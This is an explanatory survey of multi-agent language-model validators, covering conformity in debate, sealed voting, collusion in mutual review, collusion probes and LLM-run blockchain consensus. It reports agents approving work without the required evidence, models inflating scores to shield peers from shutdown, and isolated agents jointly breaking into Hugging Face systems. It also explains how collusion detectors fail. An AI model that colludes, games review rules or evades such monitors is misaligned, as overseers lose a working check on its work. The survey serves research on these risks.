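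In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied actual discussions instead of using scripted peers. Ten copies of a small model (7 to 8 billion parameters) exchanged answers and reasons over three rounds. In the worst case, agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's were at least as accurate, even though the discussions used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Reading just two peers' responses was enough to produce high conformity.

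*SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers, which is closer to what validators do. In one panel, three copies of Qwen3-4B debated whenever their first verdicts differed. In 35–40% of those cases, the wrong side persuaded a correct judge to change its verdict. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.8% to 87.0%, presumably because most cases needed no debate and some debates corrected errors. When weaker models replaced two of the copies, accuracy fell to 84.5%.

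An agent's stated confidence may not drop when other agents sway it toward a wrong answer. In one test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate cut the accuracy of Gemma judges from 61.5% to 28.4%, while their average stated confidence rose slightly, from 93.8 to 94.3 out of 100. Offering a reward doesn't seem to help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents who were promised a payoff for each correct answer abandoned correct answers about as often as they did without the promise, and in many cases more often.

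### When discussion corrects errors

Discussion sometimes helps a lot, as when Ruan and colleagues let a weak model read a stronger model's reasoning on competition maths. The gains are usually much smaller when the agents are similar. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate with an immediate vote among three agents. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for Qwen and Gemma models, with no clear gain for Llama. It also changed how strongly the agents' errors depended on each other, so an acceptance threshold based on votes cast without discussion may be wrong for votes cast after discussion.

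Suppose a share *a* of the agents start with the right answer. Discussion misleads a share *h* of these and corrects a share *c* of the others. Average accuracy rises only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *h*.

If 80% of agents start out right, discussion raises that share only if wrong agents switch to the right answer at more than four times the rate at which right agents switch to a wrong one. The required ratio is lower when fewer agents start out right, so discussion can improve a weak group's accuracy even if the same switching rates would reduce a strong group's.

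Both rates depend on which answer has the majority at the start. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority were right at the end more than 97% of the time. Models differed much more in how well they resisted a wrong majority. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that a unanimous wrong group misled models much more effectively than a unanimous right group corrected them. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably fix this, although it had halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' tests.

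The other main factor is whether an agent can check the answer on its own. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compared six ways of making models resist wrong peers. Each method that increased resistance also made models less willing to accept correction from peers that were right. Models were most likely to reject a wrong consensus when they could work out the answer themselves. This fits the competition maths result, since a solution is often easier to check than to find.

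Telling validators to stand firm unless they are wrong doesn't solve the problem. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that changing an answer is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so filtering out harmful changes would require already knowing whether it was right. Better evidence can settle that question, but more argument about the same evidence may not. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), when a debating panel and a single reference model disagreed, the panel was right in 54.3% of cases on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third.

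In the warehouse, a validator might object that the purchase order lists only 15 pumps. The others can check the order, so discussion should help. If the validator objects only that 51 "seems high", the others have nothing to check and will probably go with the majority.

### Procedures that protect independent judgement

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2025) provides the best measurements of what happens when voters can see each other's names and votes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed answers to graduate-level science questions and then voted on them. The table compares the paper's results with the evidence for other procedures.

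| Procedure | Main cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the votes so far | Voters can't learn from earlier votes | The answer with the first vote won 54.1% of the time, compared with 67.8% when votes were visible |
| Hide who wrote each answer | Voters can't give a known expert more weight | Ties on 14.1% of questions, compared with 23.2% when names were visible |
| Sealed first ballots, then discussion | A second vote | No direct test, but small models that revised alone did at least as well as those that debated |
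| Commit-and-reveal voting | An extra round of messages | Apparently untested with language models |
| Share evidence before voting | More to read, and a false document can mislead everyone | No direct test of sharing evidence without verdicts |
| Record a reason for each changed vote | More text to write and check | No direct test |

Tian and colleagues measured which answers won in these comparisons, but not how often the winners were right. An answer that gets the first vote may also win because it is good, which is why the figure is above half even with hidden votes. Making votes visible raised the figure by nearly 14 percentage points, and some agents gave the existing majority as the reason for their vote.

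Hiding votes adds little overhead when the validators work in parallel. A ledger like LogAct's, which sets permissions by type of entry, can let validators submit votes but not read them. The program that counts the votes can still stop as soon as it has enough.

Names can be hidden from the validators in the same way, while the counting program still checks every signature. When Tian and colleagues revealed the names, the share of questions on which GPT-5's answer won rose from 29.8% to 40.9%. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, went further and removed the labels that distinguish an agent's own answer from its peers'. They found that agents deferred too much to their peers far more often than they held too firmly to their own answers.

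Sealed first ballots also preserve opinions that agents might not express in a group. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a group privately opposed a position, but many went along with it in conversation. When asked in private, they underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. A transcript of that discussion would have suggested broad support. Sealed ballots do not prevent errors that validators share before they communicate, such as those caused by the misprinted delivery note.

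Commit-and-reveal voting achieves the same secrecy when no single party can be trusted to hold the ballots. Each validator combines its vote, its identity and a long random number, and publishes a *hash* of the result, a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Once all the hashes are in, the validators publish their votes and random numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes. The random number prevents observers from discovering a vote early by hashing "approve" and "reject" and comparing the results, while the identity prevents a validator from copying another's hash and later its vote instead of judging the proposal itself.

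A validator can still wait to see the other votes and then refuse to reveal its own. If the acceptance rule counts a missing vote as a rejection, this tactic can block a proposal but can't pass one. For a company that runs all its own validators, ordinary access permissions are simpler and don't allow this tactic.

An operator could combine several of these procedures by collecting sealed ballots first and allowing discussion only after a close vote. The validators would then share their evidence without names or vote counts and cast a second sealed ballot. With the error rates of the earlier five-validator panel, the first vote would split three to two on about a quarter of good proposals and a third of bad ones. Keeping the first ballots in the ledger would let the operator measure whether discussion corrected more votes than it made wrong.

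Recording why each validator changed its vote would make the second ballot easier to audit. The acceptance rule could ignore a changed vote that cites only the majority, and accept one that cites a document the validator hadn't seen. Code can confirm that the document exists and that the validator didn't have it earlier. But this rule would also ignore a changed vote from a validator that had noticed its own arithmetic mistake, and a model's stated reason may not be what changed its vote.

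## Collusion between agents that check each other

Sealed ballots and hidden names stop validators from copying each other's votes on a single proposal. They offer less protection when the same agents review each other's work repeatedly, because the agents can learn that they benefit from approving it. The agents are then colluding, which means acting together, by agreement or habit, to pass changes that the acceptance rule forbids.

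### Three forms of collusion

Suppose warehouse agents A and B check each other's deliveries, and each may approve the other's figures only after reading the scanner's complete record. They could end up approving without the record in three ways:

- *Explicit agreement.* A offers to approve B's deliveries if B approves A's, and B accepts.
- *Reciprocal approval learned from feedback.* A approves one delivery without the record. The figures turn out to be right and both agents earn a reward, so B starts doing the same. Neither proposes a deal.
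- *Parallel rule-breaking.* A and B each conclude that the rule is a formality, without exchanging any messages about it.

In a shared error, by contrast, the agents follow the rule as they understand it. The validators that approved 51 pumps had read the delivery note and believed it. A colluding agent knows the record is missing and approves anyway, whether by agreement, by habit or on its own initiative. The figures it approves may still be correct, but the system has lost its check, because the agent would have approved wrong figures too.

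Researchers disagree about whether parallel rule-breaking counts as collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) requires some communication, but counts watching another agent's past actions as indirect communication. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, which covers competitive markets, includes coordination that agents learn from each other's behaviour. The distinction matters to operators mainly when they choose a remedy, because reading or blocking messages can stop an explicit agreement but not parallel rule-breaking, which involves no messages.

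Even competing agents will collude explicitly. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two strategic games a tool for secret collusion and told them it was unfair and harmful to others. The agents used it whenever it gave them an advantage.

### Ten episodes of mutual review

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, studied how collusion develops when nobody suggests it. Pairs of agents worked together for ten episodes, each with the same steps:

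1. Each agent solves its own task, such as testing code or extracting data. A log records everything it does with its tools.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, with a limit of 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only after it has received the other's complete log.
4. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct, and they learn which verdicts were wrong.
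5. Each agent writes a private note about the result, which it remembers in later episodes.

The logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, but five messages can carry only 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrived, and the rule required the agent to reject the work. But most of the work was correct, so an agent that followed the rule was repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong.

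*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs colluded in 93.6% of runs across ten models, counting any run in which both agents accepted without the log in at least one episode. Rzeczpospolita adds that both agents accepted in 66% of all episodes and that mutual acceptance became the norm in 79% of runs.

All three forms of collusion appeared, and a different model led in each:

| Route | What happened | Model that took it most often |
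|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | The agents agreed in their messages to accept each other's work | Gemini 3.7 Flash (90%) |
| Reciprocal approval | One agent accepted without the log and earned the reward, and the other followed | GPT-5.6 Luna (62.5%) |
| Parallel rule-breaking | Both agents separately decided to ignore the rule | Claude Opus 4.6 (68%) |

More capable models did not collude less. On ten of the task sequences, Luo and colleagues calculate collusion rates ranging from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%) and colluded in 82% of episodes.

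The game combined an impossible rule with a reward for breaking it, so these rates don't show how often agents would collude under a rule they could follow. The reward seems to have been essential. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) also ran 45 pairs for ten episodes of a shorter version without any reward, and no episode was collusive.

### Why blind approval pays

Luo and colleagues show that the points alone make blind approval attractive. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. A reviewer without the log earns an average of 10*p* points from its verdict by accepting and 10(1 − *p*) by rejecting, so accepting earns more whenever *p* is above 1/2. The agents got about 87% of tasks right, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3.

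An obvious remedy is to penalise reviewers for accepting bad work. Suppose a verdict earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, with an extra penalty λ (lambda) for accepting bad work. The average rewards are then:

- accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)
- reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

Rejecting pays more only if λ is greater than

(4*p* − 2) ÷ (1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.87, the penalty has to exceed about 11. It would have to exceed 36 if agents were right 95% of the time, and 196 if they were right 99% of the time. The incentive to skip checking therefore grows as agents become more accurate. In the earlier voting calculations, the penalty has to raise κ, the weight on false acceptances, above 1.

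Blind approval would be a reasonable policy if an operator cared only about average results and bad work did little damage. But *p* may not stay at 0.87 once agents learn that nobody reads their logs. A careless agent could then skip its own checks, and a compromised one could get a harmful change approved.

However, Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash's collusion fell from 72% to zero when the researchers rewarded acceptance itself, whether or not the work was correct, so the agents weren't simply maximising their points. One explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as judging the work accurately.

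The agents' private notes support this explanation. In the published runs, 98 of 100 agents using Qwen3.6-27B wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. Typically, the agent took the complete log to be impossible to send and decided that less evidence would be enough. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

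### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Cahyono tested whether collusion that starts with a reward ends when the reward is removed. He used three models, two rounds of messages per episode and only code-checking tasks. For each model, he saved the histories of 15 pairs at their second mutual acceptance, then resumed each history with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log afterwards.

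| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance without the log costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops, and both agents' memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

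Incentives don't fully explain the penalty results. With a 10-point penalty, accepting without the log earns an average of 10*p* − 10, which is never above zero, while rejecting never earns less than zero. An agent that took the new scoring into account and was maximizing its points would have gone back to rejecting. The agents had only four episodes to notice the change, but most kept accepting even when the audit message explained it.

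The collusion depended on the agents' memories. Erasing all of their memories ended it. When researchers erased only one part (the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts), collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and erased part.

Replacing one agent only partially worked. After the reward stopped, the new agents never accepted without the log, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted without the log in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If a system requires only one other agent's approval, the proposals this agent accepts that way would still pass unchecked.

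Making the acceptance rule possible to follow was the most effective remedy. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, even though they had kept their memories and nobody had punished them. An operator should therefore check whether honest agents can comply with the rule before trying to deter collusion.

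The persistence rates may be too high for pairs in general, because Cahyono kept running only the pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that take longer to start colluding might also stop more easily.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues trained a model to keep following the rule without changing the game. Their method, PROVE, gives each verdict a training reward that depends on whether the evidence arrived:

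| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by one point whatever the value of *p*. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting without evidence, so the model has no reason to reject everything. Ordinary code compares the messages with the original to decide whether the log arrived, so no model has to judge this.

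During training, the agents still saw the game's misleading feedback. Training used the new reward only to adjust the model's weights. The reward also covered steps other than verdicts. A private note received the same reward as the next verdict, and work on the agent's own task was rewarded for a correct answer. Without the reward for correct answers, the model got worse at its tasks.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it for ten episodes on ten new task sequences. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 87.0% to 86.5%. The trained model also resisted collusion when paired with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner did so in 69%.

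The improvement held with a reworded rule and with other message limits, but all the tests used the same kind of game, with only two agents. The method also needs evidence that code can recognise, so it can handle a rule such as "approve only after the tests pass" but not "approve only if the argument is convincing".

Agents that receive the complete log can still review it poorly. Luo and colleagues also tested a version in which the complete log could be sent. Their figures imply that the trained agents in that version accepted 15 of 28 pieces of defective work, compared with 18 of 26 for the untrained agents, which is a small improvement in a small sample. Most of the improvement in rejecting bad work came from the version in which the trained agents rejected almost everything.

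If code can tell whether a validator received the complete log, the program that counts votes could ignore approvals from any validator that didn't. This would stop these acceptances for every model without any training. Luo and colleagues' training is more useful where the system can check for evidence during training but not in normal operation.

### Leniency towards a threatened peer

Some models favour other agents even when they gain nothing from it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) found that every model it evaluated, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Rundong Yang) lists inflating scores as one way models do this. A reviewer with information that a low score will lead to another agent's shutdown may therefore give a higher score.

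A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the main effect in five models. It found no significant difference between protecting an AI agent from shutdown and protecting a human employee from dismissal. The models may therefore be reluctant to seriously harm anyone they are asked to assess, rather than loyal to other AI systems.

Such leniency could undermine the graduated sanctions that Paglieri and colleagues proposed for their swarm. If validators know that a third rejection will suspend an agent, they may become more forgiving just when its work deserves the most scrutiny. A simple precaution is to tell validators what evidence to judge but not how their verdict will affect the agent, and to let a separate program apply the penalties.

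### Measuring collusion by its effects

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by its results as well as by what agents write, because agents may collude without discussing it or discuss it without doing it. The agents allocate hospital transfers, software tasks or meetings, and a formula scores how good each allocation is for the whole group.

The main measure is *regret*, the amount by which an outcome falls short of the best one available. Let *F*(*x*) be the value of allocation *x* to the group, and *x*\* the best allocation. The regret is

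*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*).

If the best allocation in the warehouse is worth 100 and the agents choose one worth 88, the regret is 12. A group of agents is collusive in this sense if its choices cause at least a set amount of regret. In practice, Nakamura and colleagues compare the group's result with that of the same kind of agents without a private channel, because ordinary mistakes also cause regret.

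Another measure, the *coalition advantage*, shows whether suspected colluders benefit more than the other agents. It is based on how much more each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. If this averages 2 for two suspected colluders and 6 for the other three agents, the coalition advantage is 6 − 2 = 4, meaning that the pair did better for itself than the others did.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving pairs of agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The coalition advantage rose for 11 models. A language model also read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5, and this score rose by at least one point for only two models. When the researchers told the pairs to maximise their own joint reward, the coalition advantage rose for 15 models, and the collusion score rose by at least one point for 15.

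The results for the uninstructed pairs are weak evidence that private channels cause collusion. Even if the channel had no effect and a rise was as likely as a fall, 11 or more of the 19 models would show a rise about a third of the time. The pairs could also communicate more than the other agents, which might have improved their results even without secrecy.

The experiments give more convincing evidence of a gap between what agents say and what they do. Nakamura and colleagues found cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but then often made ordinary choices. The plan might be impossible to carry out, or the agents might coordinate badly. Across models, collusion in messages and collusion in actions did not track each other closely. An incriminating message is a good reason to examine the votes, but messages alone don't prove whether the agents changed the outcome.

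The warehouse has no formula for the best possible vote, but its operator could use the ledger to make a similar comparison. Suppose A approves 60% of B's proposals that later prove to be bad, but only 25% of other agents' bad proposals. A may be favouring B, or the two may run similar models that make the same mistakes. The operator could temporarily hide from A who wrote each proposal. If the gap disappears, A was probably favouring B. If it remains, shared errors are more likely, unless A can recognise B's work by its style.

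### Looking for collusion inside the models

Another approach is to examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in these activations. Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark to test whether probes can detect collusion.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions. Four agents voted on a question such as a medical or financial decision, and in half the runs some of them had instructions to steer the vote secretly. The researchers scored each agent with a probe and used several methods to combine the scores into one for the group. They then applied the same probes to tasks the probes hadn't been trained on.

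They report results as *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a card game in which two agents exchanged disguised signals, the best method for each of four models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the training task, caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs.

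Detection was less reliable elsewhere. No single method was best on every task, so an operator wouldn't know in advance which to trust. The probes transferred only partially to settings where collusion emerged without instructions, as it did in the mutual reviews. In one of those settings, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so monitoring the text wouldn't have helped much either.

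The timing of a test can also make detection look easier than it is. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that NARCBench scores each run after the vote, when the result is already in the data. In their own benchmark, a rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote, but it detected nothing before the vote, when an operator could still stop the change.

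Mohsin and Rahman also identified a flaw in how researchers had chosen the agents for these tests. Every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the instruction and refused it. The published probe couldn't distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained on such refusals scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

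The decision to collude does seem to leave some trace. When Mohsin and Rahman gave all the agents the same prompt and let them choose whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. It caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. That is useful for deciding which cases to investigate, but not for punishing agents automatically, because if one decision in 1,000 were collusive, only about one alarm in 23 would be genuine.

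Probes also require access to a model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give customers. An operator that uses several closed models to reduce shared errors may have to rely on their votes and messages to detect collusion.

### Are many diverse agents safer?

In 2022, the researcher Eric Drexler argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* that people could use several powerful AI systems to check each other, even if they didn't fully trust any of them. The usual objection was that the systems would conspire against their users. Drexler replied that collusion among many different systems is fragile, because they must coordinate on the same deception and any one of them could expose it.

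He argued that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows, and as they differ more in their training, knowledge and goals. It is also harder if they have no shared history, can't communicate freely and don't expect to meet again. Developers can choose many of these conditions, and can also reward some systems for finding faults in the work of others.

A calculation shows why this argument is appealing. If each participant has an independent 10% chance of exposing a plot, the plot survives with probability 0.9ⁿ for *n* participants, which is 59% with 5 participants, 12% with 20 and 0.5% with 50.

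Some evidence supports Drexler. Cahyono cites experiments with pricing agents in which adding sellers reduced collusion, though not steadily. In his own work, newcomers always began by following the rule. In the DeepMind swarm, most agents that knew about the trick refused to use it, although they all ran the same model.

But the calculation depends on the agents deciding independently, and similar models may all make the same choice. Cahyono cites another study in which models from the same family more often settled on the same option when they couldn't communicate. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that were supposed to be isolated from each other worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so using many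 agents doesn't guarantee that they won't collude.

Repeated contact also weakens the protection, which is consistent with Drexler's argument that a shared history is one of the conditions that favour collusion. Agents maintaining a shared record meet constantly, and the ledger preserves their past votes and reasons. Erasing an agent's own memory may not help much if it can read in the ledger that everyone approves deliveries that lack the scanner's record. An operator could let validators read the current state and the evidence for each proposal but not earlier votes, and could change which agents review each other.

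Different models can also respond to the same incentive in the same way. With the reward still in place, Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a newcomer running a different model. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. It also appeared in 38 of 90 runs when both agents were new and ran different models, so an existing colluder made collusion more likely but wasn't necessary.

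Drexler's argument may not cover mutual review, mainly because these agents have no secret that one of them could profit from exposing. In a conspiracy, each member has to trust the others and may gain by betraying them. In Shi and colleagues' game, an agent earned more by accepting blindly, whatever the other agent did. Because the two agents shared the reward, an agent that went back to following the rule usually lowered both their scores. Drexler's argument therefore applies better to a secret plan to pass a harmful change than to a gradual loss of standards.

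Dissenting agents also need a way to affect the result. If a proposal needs approval from three of five agents, three colluders can pass it, and the other two can only object. Their objections matter if someone investigates them or if the system automatically pauses disputed proposals.

Rewarding validators for finding faults, as Drexler suggests, could give them a reason not to collude. But the reward has to depend on demonstrating a fault, not just on rejecting the work. Suppose 87% of work is good and approving good work earns 1 point. A validator without evidence would do best by approving everything if rejecting bad work earned less than about 6.7 points, and by rejecting everything if it earned more. A reward for a reproducible fault, such as a failed test or a purchase order that contradicts the delivery, avoids both problems because a validator can't earn it without looking at the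 evidence.

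## Public ledgers with language models as validators

A company that runs its own validators knows how many there are and who controls them. Anyone may join a public ledger, or blockchain, so one operator can start 1,000 programs under 1,000 names and outvote everyone else. Any rule that gives each participant one vote is vulnerable to this kind of attack, called a *Sybil attack*.

### Weighting votes by stake

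Public ledgers tie voting power to something hard to duplicate. Bitcoin uses computing work, and some systems use reputation earned over time. Many newer ledgers use *stake*, a deposit that a validator can lose for misbehaving. AltLayer's *Staking/Slashing Layer* cites Sybil attacks as the reason for requiring a deposit from every participant.

Stake measures how much a validator can lose, not how accurate it is. A validator with a deposit ten times larger than another's may run the same model on the same misprinted delivery note, so both can make the same mistake.

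GenLayer, a blockchain whose validators run language models, requires each validator to stake at least 42,000 GEN, the blockchain's own token. It admits up to 1,000 validators, taking those with the highest stakes. How often a validator is selected depends on a weight that grows with the square root of its stake, so doubling the stake raises that weight by only about 41%. According to GenLayer, this prevents large holders from dominating.

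However, holders can also gain weight under the square root by posing as several validators. A holder with 4.2 million GEN in one validator has 10 times the weight of a minimum-stake validator, but 100 times if the stake is split among 100 validators. Splitting therefore cancels the protection entirely, although the holder has to run 100 nodes, and small validators lose their places if the 1,000 places fill up.

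### Accepting answers that differ in wording

Two models that read the same delivery note will rarely describe it in the same words, so GenLayer can't simply compare outputs character by character. It handles a task in four steps:

1. A *leader* runs the task and proposes a result.
2. The other validators test the result and submit encrypted votes. GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism* gives a default committee of five, including the leader, drawn at random.
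3. The validators reveal their votes. If a majority accepts, the result stands for now. Otherwise a new leader tries, and if every leader fails, the shared state stays unchanged.
4. Anyone can appeal to a larger committee during a set period, after which the result is final.

The developer of each application chooses the test in step 2. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* describes several kinds, shown here with warehouse examples.

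| Test | What the validator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Repeats the task and requires identical output | The purchase order number |
| Selected fields | Repeats the task and compares only the fields that matter | Both found 15 pumps but explained it differently |
| Tolerance | Repeats the task and allows a small numerical difference | Two market prices within 2% of each other |
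| Comparison by a model | Repeats the task and asks a model whether the answers are equivalent | Two descriptions of a damaged crate |
| Check against the source | Judges the leader's answer without writing its own | A summary of a supplier's contract |

Small mistakes in these tests can matter a lot. In one of GenLayer's examples, validators score content from 0 to 10 and accept a difference of one point, but a score of 0 means rejection. Without a special rule for zero, a validator that rejected the content with a 0 would still accept a leader's score of 1. A dishonest leader could also exploit a tolerance, for example by reporting every price 2% in its own favour.

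GenLayer warns developers most strongly against tests that check only the format of the leader's output. If validators confirm only that the leader returned a permitted verdict and a confidence between 0 and 100, the leader still decides the verdict alone, however many validators vote.

### Deliberating until everyone agrees

*Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a blockchain whose validators try to reach unanimous agreement through discussion. Each node's model first answers alone. The models then read each other's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of turns. If they all agree, the ledger stores the whole discussion. If they don't agree by the last turn, the discussion is "hung" and the ledger records an empty block. The agents can retry the problem only with a different set of participants.

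For questions with several acceptable answers, the system uses *graded consensus*. It accepts a policy if the share of honest agents proposing it reaches a threshold θ (theta). Its confidence in the outcome is the average share for the accepted policies. Suppose θ is 0.6 and five honest agents suggest changes to the warehouse. All five want more shelves, four want longer hours and two want a new scanner. The system accepts the first two policies with a confidence of (1 + 0.8) ÷ 2, or 0.9. Because the average leaves out rejected policies, confidence cannot fall below θ, even if the agents disagreed about everything else.

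The treatment of adversaries is weak. The definitions count only honest agents, but a ledger can't identify them. If it counts everyone, one hostile agent can block any decision. With five agents that each have a 5% chance of refusing to agree, 23% of discussions would hang. Replacing the participants helps only if the hostile operator can't rejoin under new names. Pokharel and colleagues leave such Sybil attacks to future work, suggesting reputation as a defence.

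Their proofs of consistency and liveness also establish less than those names suggest. The consistency proof assumes what it needed to show, that honest agents eventually give the same answer. The liveness proof relies on the ledger continuing to add blocks, including empty ones. PBFT makes the stronger guarantee that requests eventually go through.

Pokharel and colleagues ran their experiments with two Llama models and no hostile agents. Three agents with two turns of discussion took 2 minutes 33 seconds to agree, and five agents with three turns took 5 minutes 32 seconds. The larger model became more accurate over successive rounds, while the smaller one levelled off or got worse. Accuracy on school maths problems was 80%, but they compare this with published results from systems that used different models, so it is hard to tell what the protocol contributed.

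### Accuracy in tests and in use

In its documentation, GenLayer cites Condorcet's jury theorem to claim that a group of independent validators is more likely to be right than any individual. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how often its committees are right. The available figures concern speed and adoption. In *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, co-founder Albert Castellana says the average transaction takes about 100 seconds and a decision becomes final after 30 minutes if nobody appeals.

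GenLayer's main application, Internet Court, is meant to settle disputes between AI agents. According to Forbes' *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* (July 2026), 26 other companies support it, but its use so far appears limited to tasks such as assessing disputed pictures for the social platform Collective Memory. COIN360 reports that GenLayer's foundation did not confirm whether the court's rulings would be binding.

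Better measurements come from tests of *oracles*, services that report outside facts to a blockchain. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, need them to determine which bets won. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites tests by Chainlink Labs in which a single-model oracle was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of questions about politics and cryptocurrency. Sports results are usually unambiguous and widely published, so the lower range is a better guide to proposals that need judgement.

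Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, studied disputed bets on Polymarket, a large prediction market. Holders of the UMA token settle these disputes by voting. Models with web access agreed with the token holders' final resolution in 89.58% of cases, though the token holders can be wrong. The models also couldn't reliably predict which bets would be disputed, so an operator probably couldn't use them to reserve larger committees for the difficult cases.

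### When checking costs more than it earns

Running a model costs money, and a validator that approves everything without looking saves that money. Suppose a validator earns *r* when its vote matches the outcome, loses *S* when it doesn't, and pays *c* to check a proposal. A share *q* of proposals is good, and all the other validators check perfectly. The average rewards are:

- check: *r* − *c*
- approve blindly: *qr* − (1 − *q*)*S*

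Checking pays only if

*c* < (1 − *q*)(*r* + *S*).

If 95% of proposals are good and *r* is 1, a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.05 with no penalty, or less than 0.55 with a penalty of 10. The incentive to skip checking grows as the work improves, which Luo and colleagues also found for pairs of reviewers.

Real penalties can be small. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, the penalty for one of the committees equals the missed reward, according to eth2book's *Technical Overview*. With a penalty of that size, checking in the example would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.10.

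It is unclear what a GenLayer validator loses by voting wrongly. GenLayer's penalties page lists only missed deadlines as an offence, while its staking page also lists supporting fraudulent transactions. Writing as a member of the project in *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus*, jmlago (2025) says that dissenters are penalized too. If missed deadlines are the only offence, a validator that promptly approves everything risks losing only some rewards.

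The analysis so far assumes that the other validators all check perfectly. If they all approve blindly instead, every proposal passes and each validator earns *r*, even for approving bad proposals. A validator that checks and votes honestly pays *c* and is in the minority whenever a proposal is bad. With a penalty of 10, it earns an average of 0.45 − *c*, compared with 1 for approving blindly. A larger penalty would reduce the honest validator's average earnings further.

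More generally, let *m* be the probability that the committee rejects a bad proposal. Assuming that good proposals always pass, checking pays only if

*c* < (1 − *q*)(2*m* − 1)(*r* + *S*).

With a penalty of 10, the limit is 0.55 when *m* is 1 and 0.33 when *m* is 0.8. When *m* is 0.5 or less, a validator gains nothing by checking, even if checking is free. Penalties for disagreeing with the majority therefore reinforce what the majority already does.

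### Rewards for matching the majority

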